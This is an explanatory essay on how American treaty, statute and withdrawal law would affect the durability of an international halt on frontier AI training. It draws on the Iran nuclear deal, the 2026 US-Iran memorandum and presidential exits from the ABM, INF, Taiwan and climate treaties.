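# How domestic law could hold a country to an international halt on frontier AI

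## How one government can bind the next

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Under an international halt, states would agree to stop the development of systems above a stated level of capability or training compute, which is the amount of calculation used to build a model. No such agreement exists. Governments would negotiate one with each other, but most of the work would take place within each country, where officials would have to inspect data centres and, if necessary, prosecute the firms that own them. How long a halt lasted would therefore depend a good deal on domestic law, including how far it lets the government that signs the agreement bind later ones.

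*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft agreement published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans any training run above $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps that make up training), monitors runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, tracks AI chips from the factory onward and outlaws research that leads towards superintelligence. The ceiling is low, since by the paper's figures DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation to train. The halt would last until researchers know how to build systems far smarter than people without losing control of them, which could take decades.

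A thirty-year halt would span seven or eight American presidential elections and fifteen elections to the House of Representatives. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead in the technology. A president who took office in year twelve would easily see these losses, but if the halt had worked, the catastrophe it was meant to prevent would not have happened.

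Lawyers call the remedy entrenchment, which means making a legal commitment harder to undo than an ordinary government decision. In the *Yale Law Journal*, Levinson and Sachs distinguish formal entrenchment, such as a statute that forbids its own repeal or sets stricter requirements for repeal, from the ways politicians lock in a policy without changing the formal rules.

A commitment can fail in three ways, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the others. Withdrawal is lawful exit under the agreement's terms, usually after a notice period. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, as the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2018) explains, a party could give notice only three years after the agreement entered into force, and then had to wait another year. Breach is a violation by a state that is still a party, such as openly letting a laboratory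 train a model above the ceiling. Non-enforcement at home leaves the agreement in place, and perhaps the statute implementing it, but inspectors stop visiting and prosecutors bring no cases. That may well put the state in breach as well, though other governments could take years to find out.

### The American instruments

The United States could commit to a halt or write one into its own law in six legal forms. They are listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

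| Instrument | What it is | Who must agree to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | An understanding between governments with no legal force | The president |
| Sole executive agreement | A binding international agreement that rests on the president's own constitutional powers | The president |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A binding international agreement that rests on an ordinary act of Congress, passed before or after the deal | The president and a majority of each house |
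| Senate-approved treaty | An agreement under Article II of the Constitution | The president and two thirds of the senators present |
| Statute | Domestic law, with no promise to any other state | A majority of each house and the president, or two thirds of each house over a veto |
| Constitutional amendment | A change to the highest domestic law | Ordinarily two thirds of each house, then three quarters of the states |

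The Senate votes on a resolution of consent to a treaty and may attach conditions to that resolution. The president then formally ratifies the treaty, though people often call the Senate's vote "ratification." The president can also make an executive agreement under the authority of an older treaty.

Presidents have a fairly free choice among the first four forms. *Dealing with Iran*, a 2015 primer by the law professor Duncan Hollis in Opinio Juris, says that under ten per cent of modern treaties go through the Senate. The great majority rest on statutes. But almost all past arms control agreements did go to the Senate, and senators would probably see a halt as arms control. They have some power to insist that a president submit it to them. When George W. Bush considered making a nuclear arms deal with Russia as a political commitment or a sole executive agreement, senators of both parties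 objected, and he sent them what became the Moscow Treaty.

The table's order reflects both how hard each form is to make and how hard it is to undo, and the two do not always match. A treaty needs two thirds of the Senate, which is harder to win than a bare majority of both houses. But a president cannot repeal a statute alone, while presidents have long claimed the power to withdraw from treaties without Congress. There is little dispute that a president can single-handedly end the weakest forms, which are commitments the president could make without Congress. Scholars disagree about whether the same is true of congressional-executive agreements, especially those that Congress approved after the president had concluded them.

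### When a treaty is law at home

Ratifying a treaty does not always change the law that judges, police and companies must follow. A treaty is self-executing if courts apply it directly, as federal law, as soon as it is ratified. Otherwise it needs implementing legislation, a statute that turns the international obligation into domestic rules.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows how much this can matter. Texas had sentenced José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, to death for murder. The police had never told him that he could ask his consulate for help, a right under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that the United States had violated the convention in the cases of 51 named Mexicans, including Medellín. It ruled that the United States owed them a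 review of their convictions and sentences, regardless of state procedural rules. President Bush then issued a memorandum stating that the country would meet this obligation by having state courts give effect to the judgment. The Texas courts declined, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas.

Nobody in the case disputed that the United States owed the review under international law. The justices asked whether the judgment was also law in a Texas courtroom, and they found the answer in the wording of the UN Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply" with the court's decisions. They read that as a promise of future action by the political branches. The Charter's only remedy for non-compliance is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Nor could Bush's memorandum fill the gap, because turning a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law is a job for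 Congress. (A week after the memorandum his administration also gave notice of withdrawal from the protocol that had given the international court its jurisdiction.)

A halt treaty might say that each party "undertakes to prevent" training runs above the ceiling. If a company in Virginia then started such a run, a judge following the reasoning in *Medellín* would probably treat the clause as a promise that Congress will legislate. If Congress had not done so, the company would have broken no American law, and a presidential order based on the treaty alone would not change that. A court might be able to apply the clause directly if it instead read "no person shall train a model above the ceiling" and the Senate had consented on the understanding that it was self-executing.

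However carefully a treaty is drafted, a halt would almost certainly need a statute too. *Foreign Treaties in the Federal Courts*, an essay from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, notes that courts regard any treaty provision that requires spending as non-self-executing, because only Congress can appropriate money. A halt would require spending on inspectors' salaries. Since the 1970s, the Senate has also frequently declared in its resolutions of consent that a treaty is not self-executing.

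### The later-in-time rule

Even a self-executing treaty gives way to a newer statute that conflicts with it. In *Whitney v. Robertson*, an 1888 case about import duties, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a treaty with the Dominican Republic and a tariff act passed three years after it. The justices held that treaties and statutes have equal rank, and that if the two conflict "the one last in date will control the other". Benjamin Curtis, a federal judge, had explained in 1855 that otherwise Congress would need a foreign nation's consent to legislate on matters within its own powers.

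The rule can be harsh. An 1880 treaty with China let Chinese labourers already in the United States leave and come back freely, and Congress created certificates to prove their right to return. In 1888 Congress cancelled the certificates. A labourer who had left with a certificate tried to re-enter, and the Supreme Court applied the 1888 statute against him.

Suppose the Senate consents in 2028 to a self-executing treaty that bans training above the ceiling, and in 2035 Congress authorises the Department of Defense to train a model of any size. An American court would apply the 2035 act, and the United States would be in breach towards every other party. If the act had only funded "advanced AI for defence", a court would probably still enforce the treaty, because judges read statutes to avoid conflicts with treaties where they can. Congress can therefore override the treaty in domestic law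 with an ordinary majority, but it has to do so clearly.

In theory, the rule also lets a new treaty override an older statute. But the Federal Judicial Center counts only one case in which the Supreme Court has let that happen, a 1933 dispute over the seizure of a British ship carrying liquor. In that case, the government's own lawyer had asked for the result. Negotiators therefore could not count on a halt treaty to override existing statutes that promote AI.

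### Why statutes last

A statute does more at home than a treaty alone, but one Congress cannot bind the next. American judges trace this principle back to the English jurist William Blackstone, and the U.S. Supreme Court restated it in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), a case about prison terms for crack cocaine. An act of 1871 provided that a new criminal law should not reduce penalties for past offences unless it "expressly" did so. The justices held that a later Congress could make its intention plain in any words it liked, and was free to repeal the earlier act, modify it or exempt a new law from it. A later Congress could likewise repeal a halt statute by ordinary vote, even if the statute contained a clause requiring a three-quarters vote, because it could repeal that clause at the same time. Some scholars question the principle, including Posner and Vermeule (2002) in *Legislative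 Entrenchment*, but courts treat it as settled. In the orthodox view, as described in the Institute for Justice's *State Con Law Case of the Week*, a legislature binds its successors by acting together with the people to amend the constitution.

Yet an ordinary statute is hard to repeal because of the number of votes required. If Congress has made training above the ceiling a crime and a new president wants the law repealed, the repeal bill needs 218 votes in a full House of 435. A simple majority can pass it in the Senate, but under the filibuster, a Senate rule that lets a minority prolong debate indefinitely, it usually takes 60 of the 100 senators to reach that vote. So 41 senators can block repeal. If instead Congress wants repeal and the president vetoes it, an override takes two thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so 34 senators can keep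 the law in place.

The 60-vote threshold is the weak point here because it comes from the Senate's own rules, which 51 senators can change. On the thirty-sixth day of a government shutdown, President Trump told Republican senators to scrap the filibuster that afternoon, and far more of them refused than were needed to save it (Mason, Slattery and Morgan, 2025, *Senate Republicans brush off Trump's push to end filibuster*). He kept pressing in 2026 and the threshold held, but senators' opinions of it tend to depend on whether their party is in the majority. According to Cole, in *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster*, the Democratic senator John Fetterman campaigned against the rule in 2022 and defended it in 2026, when his party was in the minority, while his Republican colleague from Pennsylvania, Dave McCormick, moved from firmly supporting it towards being open to ending it under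 certain conditions.

The same threshold can also weaken a law that it protects, because enforcement needs new funding every year. Early in 2026 Senate Democrats, who held a minority of seats, refused to advance funds for Immigration and Customs Enforcement until the agency changed its practices. KIOS's *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (2026) reported in April that the agency's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, had been shut since 14 February, although nobody had repealed the immigration laws. A minority could also try to block funds for the agency that inspects data centres.

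LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* summarises a study of major repeals from 1877 to 2012, which found that they were most likely when the majority party was ideologically united and had returned to power after a long time in the minority. A halt that one party passed over the other's opposition would be most at risk of repeal under those conditions.

### What international law adds

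To other governments, a sole executive agreement, a congressional-executive agreement and a Senate-approved treaty are all treaties and equally binding, despite their differences in American law. A state cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaking one. The only exception is for a treaty concluded in "manifest" violation of a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. The Opinio Juris primer expresses doubt that a later American administration could ever use this exception, because American scholars themselves disagree about what the rules are.

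But an obligation that binds a country internationally can be unenforceable at home, as *Medellín* and the cancelled Chinese certificates show. *The Dubious Constitutional Origins of Treaty Overrides* (2022) points out that the later-in-time rule violates the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, whose relevant articles the United States accepts as binding custom, and that Congress has routinely overridden treaties anyway. American judges leave the breach to diplomacy. The Supreme Court observed in 1884 that a treaty depends on "the interest and the honor" of the governments that are party to it. A diplomatic protest would not affect the Virginia company in the example above unless its own government chose to act on it.

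The mismatch can also work in a halt's favour. If a president takes the country out of an agreement, the implementing statute stays in force, in the Congressional Research Service's reading, because only Congress can repeal a statute. But Congress can write a statute to expire when the agreement ends, as it did with the implementing acts for several trade agreements. A halt statute with such a clause would expire when the president's notice of withdrawal took effect, while one without it would probably continue to bind American laboratories until Congress repealed it.

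## The Iran nuclear deal and the weakness of a political commitment

The relevant American statutes imposed sanctions on Iran, and the nuclear deal depended on presidents continuing to suspend those sanctions. When the United States left the deal in May 2018, the statutes stayed in force, as a halt statute would if a president withdrew from the halt. But a president could end American compliance with the deal just by letting the sanctions statutes apply as written.

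In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. As Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* (2026) recounts, Iran shipped out 98 per cent of its enriched uranium, dismantled much of its nuclear infrastructure and poured concrete into the core of its only reactor capable of producing weapons-grade plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency verified these steps in January 2016. The United States then suspended its nuclear-related secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies for dealing with Iran.

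In November 2015 the State Department told Congress in a letter that the Iran nuclear deal, the JCPOA, "is not a treaty or an executive agreement, and is not a signed document," but consisted of political commitments. The law professors Bruce Ackerman and David Golove had argued that Congress had authorised the deal by statute, which would have made it a congressional-executive agreement. Opinio Juris' *State Department Confirms that Senators Rubio and Cotton were Right* read the letter as ruling out that theory. On this view, Senator Marco Rubio had been right that a new president could leave the deal without violating American or international law.

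### The Review Act and the vote of September 2015

Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (INARA) in May 2015, before the negotiators had finished. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *اتفاق إيران في مرمى «الكونغرس»*, 98 of 100 senators and 400 of 435 representatives voted for it. The Act has no expiry date and covers any agreement about Iran's nuclear programme that commits the United States to do something, whether or not the agreement is legally binding. Within five days of reaching an agreement, the president must send Congress the text, an assessment of whether Iran's compliance can be verified, and a certification that the terms meet American non-proliferation goals.

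Congress then normally has 30 days to review the agreement, though it had 60 for the 2015 deal (Davenport, 2015, *Congress Fails to Block Iran Deal*). Under the Act as passed, the president may not "waive, suspend, reduce" or "provide relief from" the statutory sanctions during the review. If Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval, he cannot grant that relief afterward either, but he can veto the resolution like any other bill.

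Senator Bob Corker, one of the Act's main architects, boasted that it took "power back from the president" (quoted in a law-review critique by Jonas and Davidson, 2022). But in one respect it made the president's task easier. A treaty needs 67 votes in a full Senate, whereas under the Review Act the deal would go ahead unless both houses voted against it, so a filibuster or a veto could save it.

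On 10 September 2015, a motion to end debate on the resolution disapproving the deal received 58 votes, two short of the 60 it needed (Siegel, 2015, *Senate Democrats Block Vote to Reject Iran Nuclear Deal, Handing Obama Victory*). Four Democrats voted with the Republicans. The other 42 senators knew they were in effect voting for the deal. A Democratic senator had told colleagues, in a speech preserved in the Congressional Record, that a vote against ending debate would be "a vote for the Iran agreement, plain and simple." The deal went ahead with the support of 42 senators, 25 fewer than a treaty would have required.

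This arithmetic is probably the main reason the Obama administration chose a political commitment. In its letter to Congress, the administration instead cited a "long-standing practice of addressing sensitive problems" through such commitments. But a treaty would have needed the votes of all 42 of those senators and 25 of the 58 who had just voted to move towards rejecting the deal. Even an ordinary act approving the deal would have needed a majority, which the administration did not have.

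### Why doing nothing ended the deal

Congress had written most of the important sanctions into statutes that let a president waive them if he judges that national security or the national interest requires it. To end most major sanctions permanently, however, the president must certify that Iran has stopped supporting international terrorism, has come off the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, and has verifiably dismantled its ballistic missiles and its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service study. The JCPOA covered only the nuclear programme, so Obama could suspend these sanctions but not abolish them.

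Waivers also expire. One statute penalises foreign banks for dealing with certain Iranian banks, which affects how Iran is paid for its oil. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026), a president can waive these sanctions for 120 days at a time by sending Congress a report and a certification. A president therefore had to keep renewing the waivers to stay in the deal, and could leave it by letting them expire. The Trump administration ended a different concession this way in April 2026. Officials told Reuters that it had decided not to renew a 30-day waiver for Iranian oil already at sea (Arab News, *US will not renew waiver on Iranian oil*, 2026). It had quietly let a similar waiver for Russian oil expire the weekend before.

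The Review Act further favoured reversal. It required the president to certify periodically that Iran was complying. If he did not, Congress could use expedited procedures to pass a bill reinstating the sanctions (Congressional Research Service, 2015), but the Act had no equivalent procedure for a bill to keep the relief in place. In October 2017, with Trump expected to withhold the certification, CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, urged Congress to make sure the waivers continued for as long as Iran kept to the deal. Congress could have forced this on an unwilling president only by passing a new statute and probably overriding his veto. Trump withheld the certification, and Congress neither restored the sanctions nor protected the waivers.

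Trump left the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had verified Iran's compliance up to then. By 5 November 2018 the Treasury had restored all the sanctions the deal had lifted. Joe Biden could have rejoined when he took office in 2021, but he kept Trump's sanctions and added hundreds of designations while his diplomats tried, without success, to negotiate a new agreement.

The sanctions are in some ways a better model for a halt than the deal was. They were restrictions based on statutes and outlasted several changes of president, whereas the relief from them had to be renewed. A halt statute built the same way would ban training above the ceiling until Congress repealed the ban, and any exemption would lapse unless a president renewed it. However, Congress would have to limit waivers much more tightly than it did for the sanctions, because a president who could suspend the ban whenever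 he judged that national security required it could let training resume without a repeal.

### What Resolution 2231 added

In July 2015 the UN Security Council endorsed the JCPOA in Resolution 2231. The claim that the United States had a legal duty to stay in the deal is based on this resolution. The UN Charter requires states to carry out the Council's decisions, so if the resolution turned the deal's promises into decisions, abandoning them would have breached the Charter.

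Several readers made versions of this argument in reply to the Opinio Juris post. One pointed out that the State Department's letter classified the deal only under American law, and that a treaty does not need a signature under international law. Another doubted that the United States could lawfully withdraw from terms that a unanimous Security Council had endorsed. In a report published days before Trump left the deal, the Congressional Research Service acknowledged the view that at least some provisions had become binding, and called the debate complex.

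The argument is hard to win because the resolution "calls upon" states to support the deal, a phrase many international lawyers read as a request. The dispute also had little practical effect in Washington. As the Congressional Research Service explained, domestic law allowed the president and Congress to restore the sanctions even if doing so violated international law.

Another part of the resolution was legally binding, and it too made reversal easier. The Council had lifted its earlier sanctions on Iran, but any party to the deal could complain of significant non-performance. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China therefore could not use their own vetoes to block this "snapback" of sanctions.

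Three European states triggered the clause in Resolution 2231 on 28 August 2025, according to Just Security's *Iran Nuclear Deal (JCPOA)*. UN sanctions were back in force in September, according to Think Tank Weekly's *Report to Congress on Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition*. Inspectors had already left Iran in June, after American and Israeli air strikes on its nuclear facilities. A similar clause in a halt agreement could impose penalties on a state that resumed training, and that state's allies would have no chance to block them. But the clause in Resolution 2231 gave Iran no comparable remedy when the United States stopped carrying out its commitments.

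### Would a treaty have survived?

Many critics of the deal say Obama should have sent it to the Senate. Luke Schumacher, a political scientist with a law degree, makes this case in *Trump's Iran Deal is Built to Fail* (2026), published in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune. He argues that the framers gave senators long, staggered terms partly so that American promises would outlast a single administration. Leaving a treaty is politically difficult for a president. Trump has threatened to withdraw from NATO, which is based on a treaty, but has not tried to, whereas he easily left the JCPOA and the Paris Agreement.

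The law would probably not have stopped Trump from leaving a treaty either. Presidents have ended Senate-approved treaties on their own, and courts have declined to decide whether the Constitution lets them. But a treaty could have slowed him down. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that leaves a treaty with an implied right of exit has to give 12 months' notice. That would have given other governments more time to respond, and if Trump had restored the sanctions during that year, the United States would have violated an obligation that still bound it.

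A treaty might also have prevented the statutory sanctions from returning just because a president let a waiver lapse. Orde Kittrie, a law professor who once negotiated nuclear agreements for the State Department, suggests in the International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* that a treaty could override the sanctions statutes, though it is uncertain whether it could do so without further legislation. Even if a treaty had overridden those statutes, Trump could still have imposed new sanctions under his emergency economic powers.

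The comparison with NATO is weaker than it looks, because a treaty needs broad support to win 67 votes, and that support makes it politically harder to abandon later. Calling the JCPOA a treaty would not have given it that support. The critics have a stronger argument when they object that the deal lacked a broad coalition. Fifty-eight senators voted to move towards rejecting Obama's deal, and its survival depended on who won the next election.

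A treaty needed the support of two thirds of the Senate, which was out of reach, so the alternative to a fragile deal was no deal. Under the deal, Iran made large, verified reductions in its nuclear programme, and it enriched uranium to much higher levels only after the United States withdrew. The lack of a stronger alternative was a reasonable defence in 2015. It carries less weight for a halt that has to last for decades, although even two years without larger training runs could give safety researchers useful time.

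### The memorandum of 2026

Trump later made his own agreement with Iran, and its legal form was even less clear. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and on 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-paragraph memorandum of understanding to end the war. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), Iran reaffirmed that it would never procure or develop nuclear weapons, and the two governments agreed to negotiate a final nuclear deal within 60 days, a period they could extend. The United States promised to issue waivers for Iranian oil immediately and to end all its sanctions as part of the final deal.

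Lawyers disagreed about whether the memorandum was binding. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *US-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) described it as a political framework. Kittrie found the text ambiguous. Both presidents had signed it, and it used words such as "undertakes" that usually signal a legal commitment, but it lacked the standard clauses on entry into force, amendment and termination.

The Review Act also applies to non-binding agreements, so this uncertainty should not have mattered to Congress. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Rubio, by then secretary of state, had told a House committee on 3 June that the administration would follow the Act once it had an agreement. Some Republican senators thought the memorandum did not need review. In Jewish Insider's *Some senators say Iran deal can skip Congress — for now* (2026), Josh Hawley compared it to "a template for further negotiations".

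The administration sent Congress the three-page text on 18 June, but evidently without the required certification or verification report. Four days later the Treasury licensed trade in Iranian oil, although the Act prohibits such sanctions relief during the 30-day review. Semafor's *Can the US waive sanctions on Iranian oil* reported that Vice President JD Vance said a Justice Department memo had left officials "quite confident that we can temporarily lift those sanctions without going to Congress". Kittrie noted that the administration had apparently not shared the department's reasoning with Congress or the public.

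Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, had predicted this in *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions*, published by Executive Functions. He considered the argument that the memorandum merely scheduled later talks, and rejected it because Iran had also promised to keep its nuclear programme as it was in the meantime. But he doubted that anyone would make the president obey. Congress would need veto-proof majorities to reject the memorandum, and a court would hear a challenge only from someone with standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court could remedy. Four years earlier, Jonas and Davidson had listed the lack of recourse against a lawless executive among the Act's failures. A halt statute that limited what a president could do would have the same weakness unless someone could enforce it in court, and the Constitution limits Congress's power to let people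 sue to enforce it.

The ceasefire broke down about two weeks after the announcement, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated. On 7 July the Treasury revoked the oil licence, due to run until 21 August, and gave companies ten days to wind down their business, according to National Law Review's *OFAC Revokes Iran General License X*. The administration had granted and withdrawn the relief within the review period, when the Act prohibited such relief. The 60 days for a final deal passed without one, and by mid-August Trump was calling the memorandum "over", as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2026) noted.

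Schumacher had expected the memorandum to meet the same fate as the JCPOA, and he wondered whether it would outlast Trump's own term. It failed within weeks, though not because a new president reversed it. Its legal form was probably not the main cause, since a treaty might not have survived the attacks in the strait either.

In early November, Vesti Kavkaza's *US approves draft agreement with Iran submitted by mediators, media report* reported an unconfirmed claim that Washington had accepted a new draft memorandum. Later that month, Trump called the June memorandum a "waste of time" and said he would rather have a long-term commitment from Iran: "You go right to a contract, forget the memorandum" (World Israel News, *Trump*, 2026).

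## Senate-approved treaties that presidents ended alone

Senate-approved treaties are the most formal promises the United States makes to other countries, and presidents have ended dozens of them without asking Congress. Curtis Bradley, a law professor at the University of Chicago, says in *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty* (Schonhardt, 2026) that presidents acting alone carried out almost all American treaty withdrawals of the past fifty years. The table lists four of these withdrawals alongside the Paris Agreement on climate change, which no president sent to the Senate.

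| Agreement | Senate vote | Notice period | Exit takes effect | Years in force for the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence treaty with Taiwan | 64 to 6 (1955) | One year | 1 January 1980 | 25 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 88 to 2 (1972) | Six months | 13 June 2002 | 30 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 93 to 5 (1988) | Six months | 2 August 2019 | 31 |
| UN climate convention | No opposition (1992) | One year | 27 February 2027 | 33 |
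| Paris Agreement, first membership | None | One year | 4 November 2020 | 4 |
| Paris Agreement, second membership | None | One year | 27 January 2026 | 5 |

A later president withdrew from each of the four treaties, even though more than nine in ten voting senators had supported it. Each treaty still bound the United States for 25 to 33 years, about as long as a halt might need to last. The Paris Agreement bound it for four years and then, after it rejoined, for five. Four cases are too few to show that the Senate's consent made the treaties last longer.

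### Carter, Goldwater and Taiwan

In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced that he would recognise the communist government in Beijing and end the 1954 treaty that committed the United States to defend Taiwan. The treaty let either side leave on a year's notice. Fifteen members of Congress, led by the Republican senator Barry Goldwater, sued. They argued that Carter needed the approval of both houses or of two thirds of the Senate, and in October 1979 a federal district court agreed. An appeals court reversed it at the end of November, holding that Carter could end the treaty as its terms allowed.

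The justices disposed of *Goldwater v. Carter* on 13 December 1979, less than three weeks before the treaty was due to end. They heard no oral argument, produced no majority opinion and ordered the lower court to dismiss the complaint. Harold Koh, a Yale law professor and former State Department legal adviser, describes their votes in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018). Four justices called the matter a political question, meaning one the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. Lewis Powell thought a court could decide it, but only once Congress and the president were in open conflict, and Congress as a whole had not opposed Carter. Thurgood Marshall voted to dismiss without giving a reason. Two others wanted a full hearing.

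William Brennan was the only justice to say whether Carter had acted lawfully. He sided with Carter, reasoning that the president alone decides which foreign governments to recognise and that ending the Taiwan treaty was part of recognising Beijing. A halt on frontier AI has nothing to do with recognition, so his opinion would do little to help a president who wanted to leave one. The case was a victory for presidential power in practice, but the Supreme Court never held that presidents have the power to end treaties alone.

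### Two arms control treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is a closer parallel to a halt, because it barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against nuclear missiles. George W. Bush wanted to build such defences, and on 13 December 2001 he gave six months' notice of withdrawal. The Arms Control Association reported that he said he would not let the country "remain in a treaty that prevents us from developing effective defenses". His formal note cited terrorists and hostile states that were seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles.

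The treaty let a party leave if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests", and each party judged for itself whether they had. Russia did not dispute that the exit was legal. If a halt treaty had the same clause, a president could easily invoke it by arguing that a rival or terrorist group was about to acquire dangerous AI and that the United States needed better AI to defend itself.

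Bush did not ask either house of Congress to approve withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Senator Russ Feingold tried to open a Senate debate in early June 2002 but failed, according to The Nation's *Denied Permission to Sue, Feingold Still Pushes ABM Treaty Fight*. On 11 June, two days before the withdrawal took effect, 32 members of the House led by Dennis Kucinich sued. Judge John Bates dismissed their suit, *Kucinich v. Bush*, on 30 December, six months after the treaty ended. He held that they lacked standing because they had suffered no personal injury. He also held that ending a treaty was a political question, at least as long as Congress had not asserted itself, according to the Arms Control Association's summary. The representatives did not appeal.

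They had sued very late, but an earlier suit might not have helped. Goldwater's case took a year from Carter's announcement to the Supreme Court's order, even though the higher courts hurried. A six-month notice period would probably run out before the courts finished, unless a judge ordered the president to wait.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile. Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw and gave formal notice the following February. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the American military tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have prohibited.

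That test came so soon partly because the INF Treaty, like the ABM Treaty, restricted the government's own weapons. Once the president had left the treaty, his armed forces were free to act. A halt would mostly restrict private companies, and the statute binding them would normally survive the exit, though the president could quietly stop enforcing it.

### The climate convention and the Paris Agreement

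The Senate consented to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change on 7 October 1992, and George H. W. Bush signed the instrument of ratification six days later. Sources disagree about whether senators approved it by voice vote or by 92 to 0, but nobody opposed it. Because the United States insisted, the convention's aim of returning rich countries' emissions to 1990 levels was not legally binding.

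Trump stayed in the convention throughout his first term, and his officials took part constructively in its meetings. On 7 January 2026 he ordered the United States to withdraw from it, along with more than 60 other agreements and bodies. No other country has ever left the convention. Trump's memorandum defined withdrawal from UN bodies as ceasing to participate in or fund them, which left some doubt about whether he would formally leave. But the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026) records that the United States gave notice of withdrawal on 27 February 2026 and that its membership ends on 27 February 2027.

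The United States had stopped behaving like a member well before that. Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, and Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, point out in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* that during 2025 the country stayed away from key meetings and did not submit a mandatory report on its greenhouse gas emissions. A notice period is meant to give other governments a year in which the departing state still keeps its promises, but in this case they got little from it.

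Nobody appears to have sued over the exit so far, though the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, considered it in January 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*. The Justice Department has cited the exit in its case against New York's climate law, which seeks payment from energy producers for their greenhouse gas emissions. The department said that leaving the treaty strengthened its argument (Clark, 2026, *DOJ*). A president who left a halt might likewise sue states that tried to keep their own limits on AI training, arguing that those limits now conflicted with American foreign policy.

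The Paris Agreement shows how much faster the country can reverse a commitment that no president has submitted to the Senate. Barack Obama joined in 2016 without a new vote by relying on the 1992 convention, as the Associated Press' *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) explains. Trump announced his withdrawal in 2017, but the agreement's waiting periods kept the country in until the day after the 2020 election. On his first day in office, Joe Biden signed the papers to rejoin, and membership resumed 30 days later. Trump gave notice of withdrawal again within a week of his second inauguration.

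The United States therefore stayed in the convention through one hostile presidency, during which it left the Paris Agreement. The convention's legal form may have helped, but Trump also had less reason to leave it because it required very little of the United States, whereas a halt would require a great deal.

The two climate agreements are also linked, since only parties to the convention may belong to the Paris Agreement. A future president who wants to rejoin the Paris Agreement must first rejoin the convention. The designers of a halt might well use a similar structure, with a basic treaty approved by the Senate and later executive agreements that lower the training ceiling as algorithms improve. If membership of the later agreements depended on the treaty, a president could leave them all with a single notice of withdrawal from the treaty.

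### Whether a president needs permission

The Constitution sets out how the president makes treaties but not who can end them. The usual answer comes from the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law* (2018), a summary of the law for courts, published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. It concludes that a president may withdraw alone if the exit is lawful under international law and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor an act of Congress has limited withdrawal. Biniaz and Galbraith call this the mainstream view, and the exit from the climate convention meets both conditions.

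The claim that a president can end a treaty alone rests mainly on practice. Presidents have done so for decades, especially since *Goldwater*, and Congress has mostly let them. The Senate's consent also permits a president to ratify a treaty but does not oblige him to. Since he may decline to join a treaty, he can plausibly claim the power to leave it, though this argument is less convincing once other countries have relied on American membership for thirty years.

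Koh rejects the mainstream view. Under his mirror principle, leaving an agreement requires the same degree of legislative approval as entering it did. A president could end a genuine sole executive agreement alone, but would need Congress to take part in leaving a treaty or a congressional-executive agreement. He would apply the principle to the Paris Agreement, because Congress knew of and supported the climate diplomacy behind it, and even to the Iran nuclear deal, because presidents were using powers over foreign commerce that Congress had delegated. He cites historical research showing that the general understanding in the nineteenth century was that Congress had to be involved in ending a treaty. That consensus broke down in the early twentieth century, and he argues that the modern consensus rests on lawyers reading far too much into *Goldwater*.

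The mirror principle would make a halt much harder to leave. *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) describes it as requiring, before a president could withdraw, either the consent of two thirds of the Senate or the approval of Congress, which a filibuster could block.

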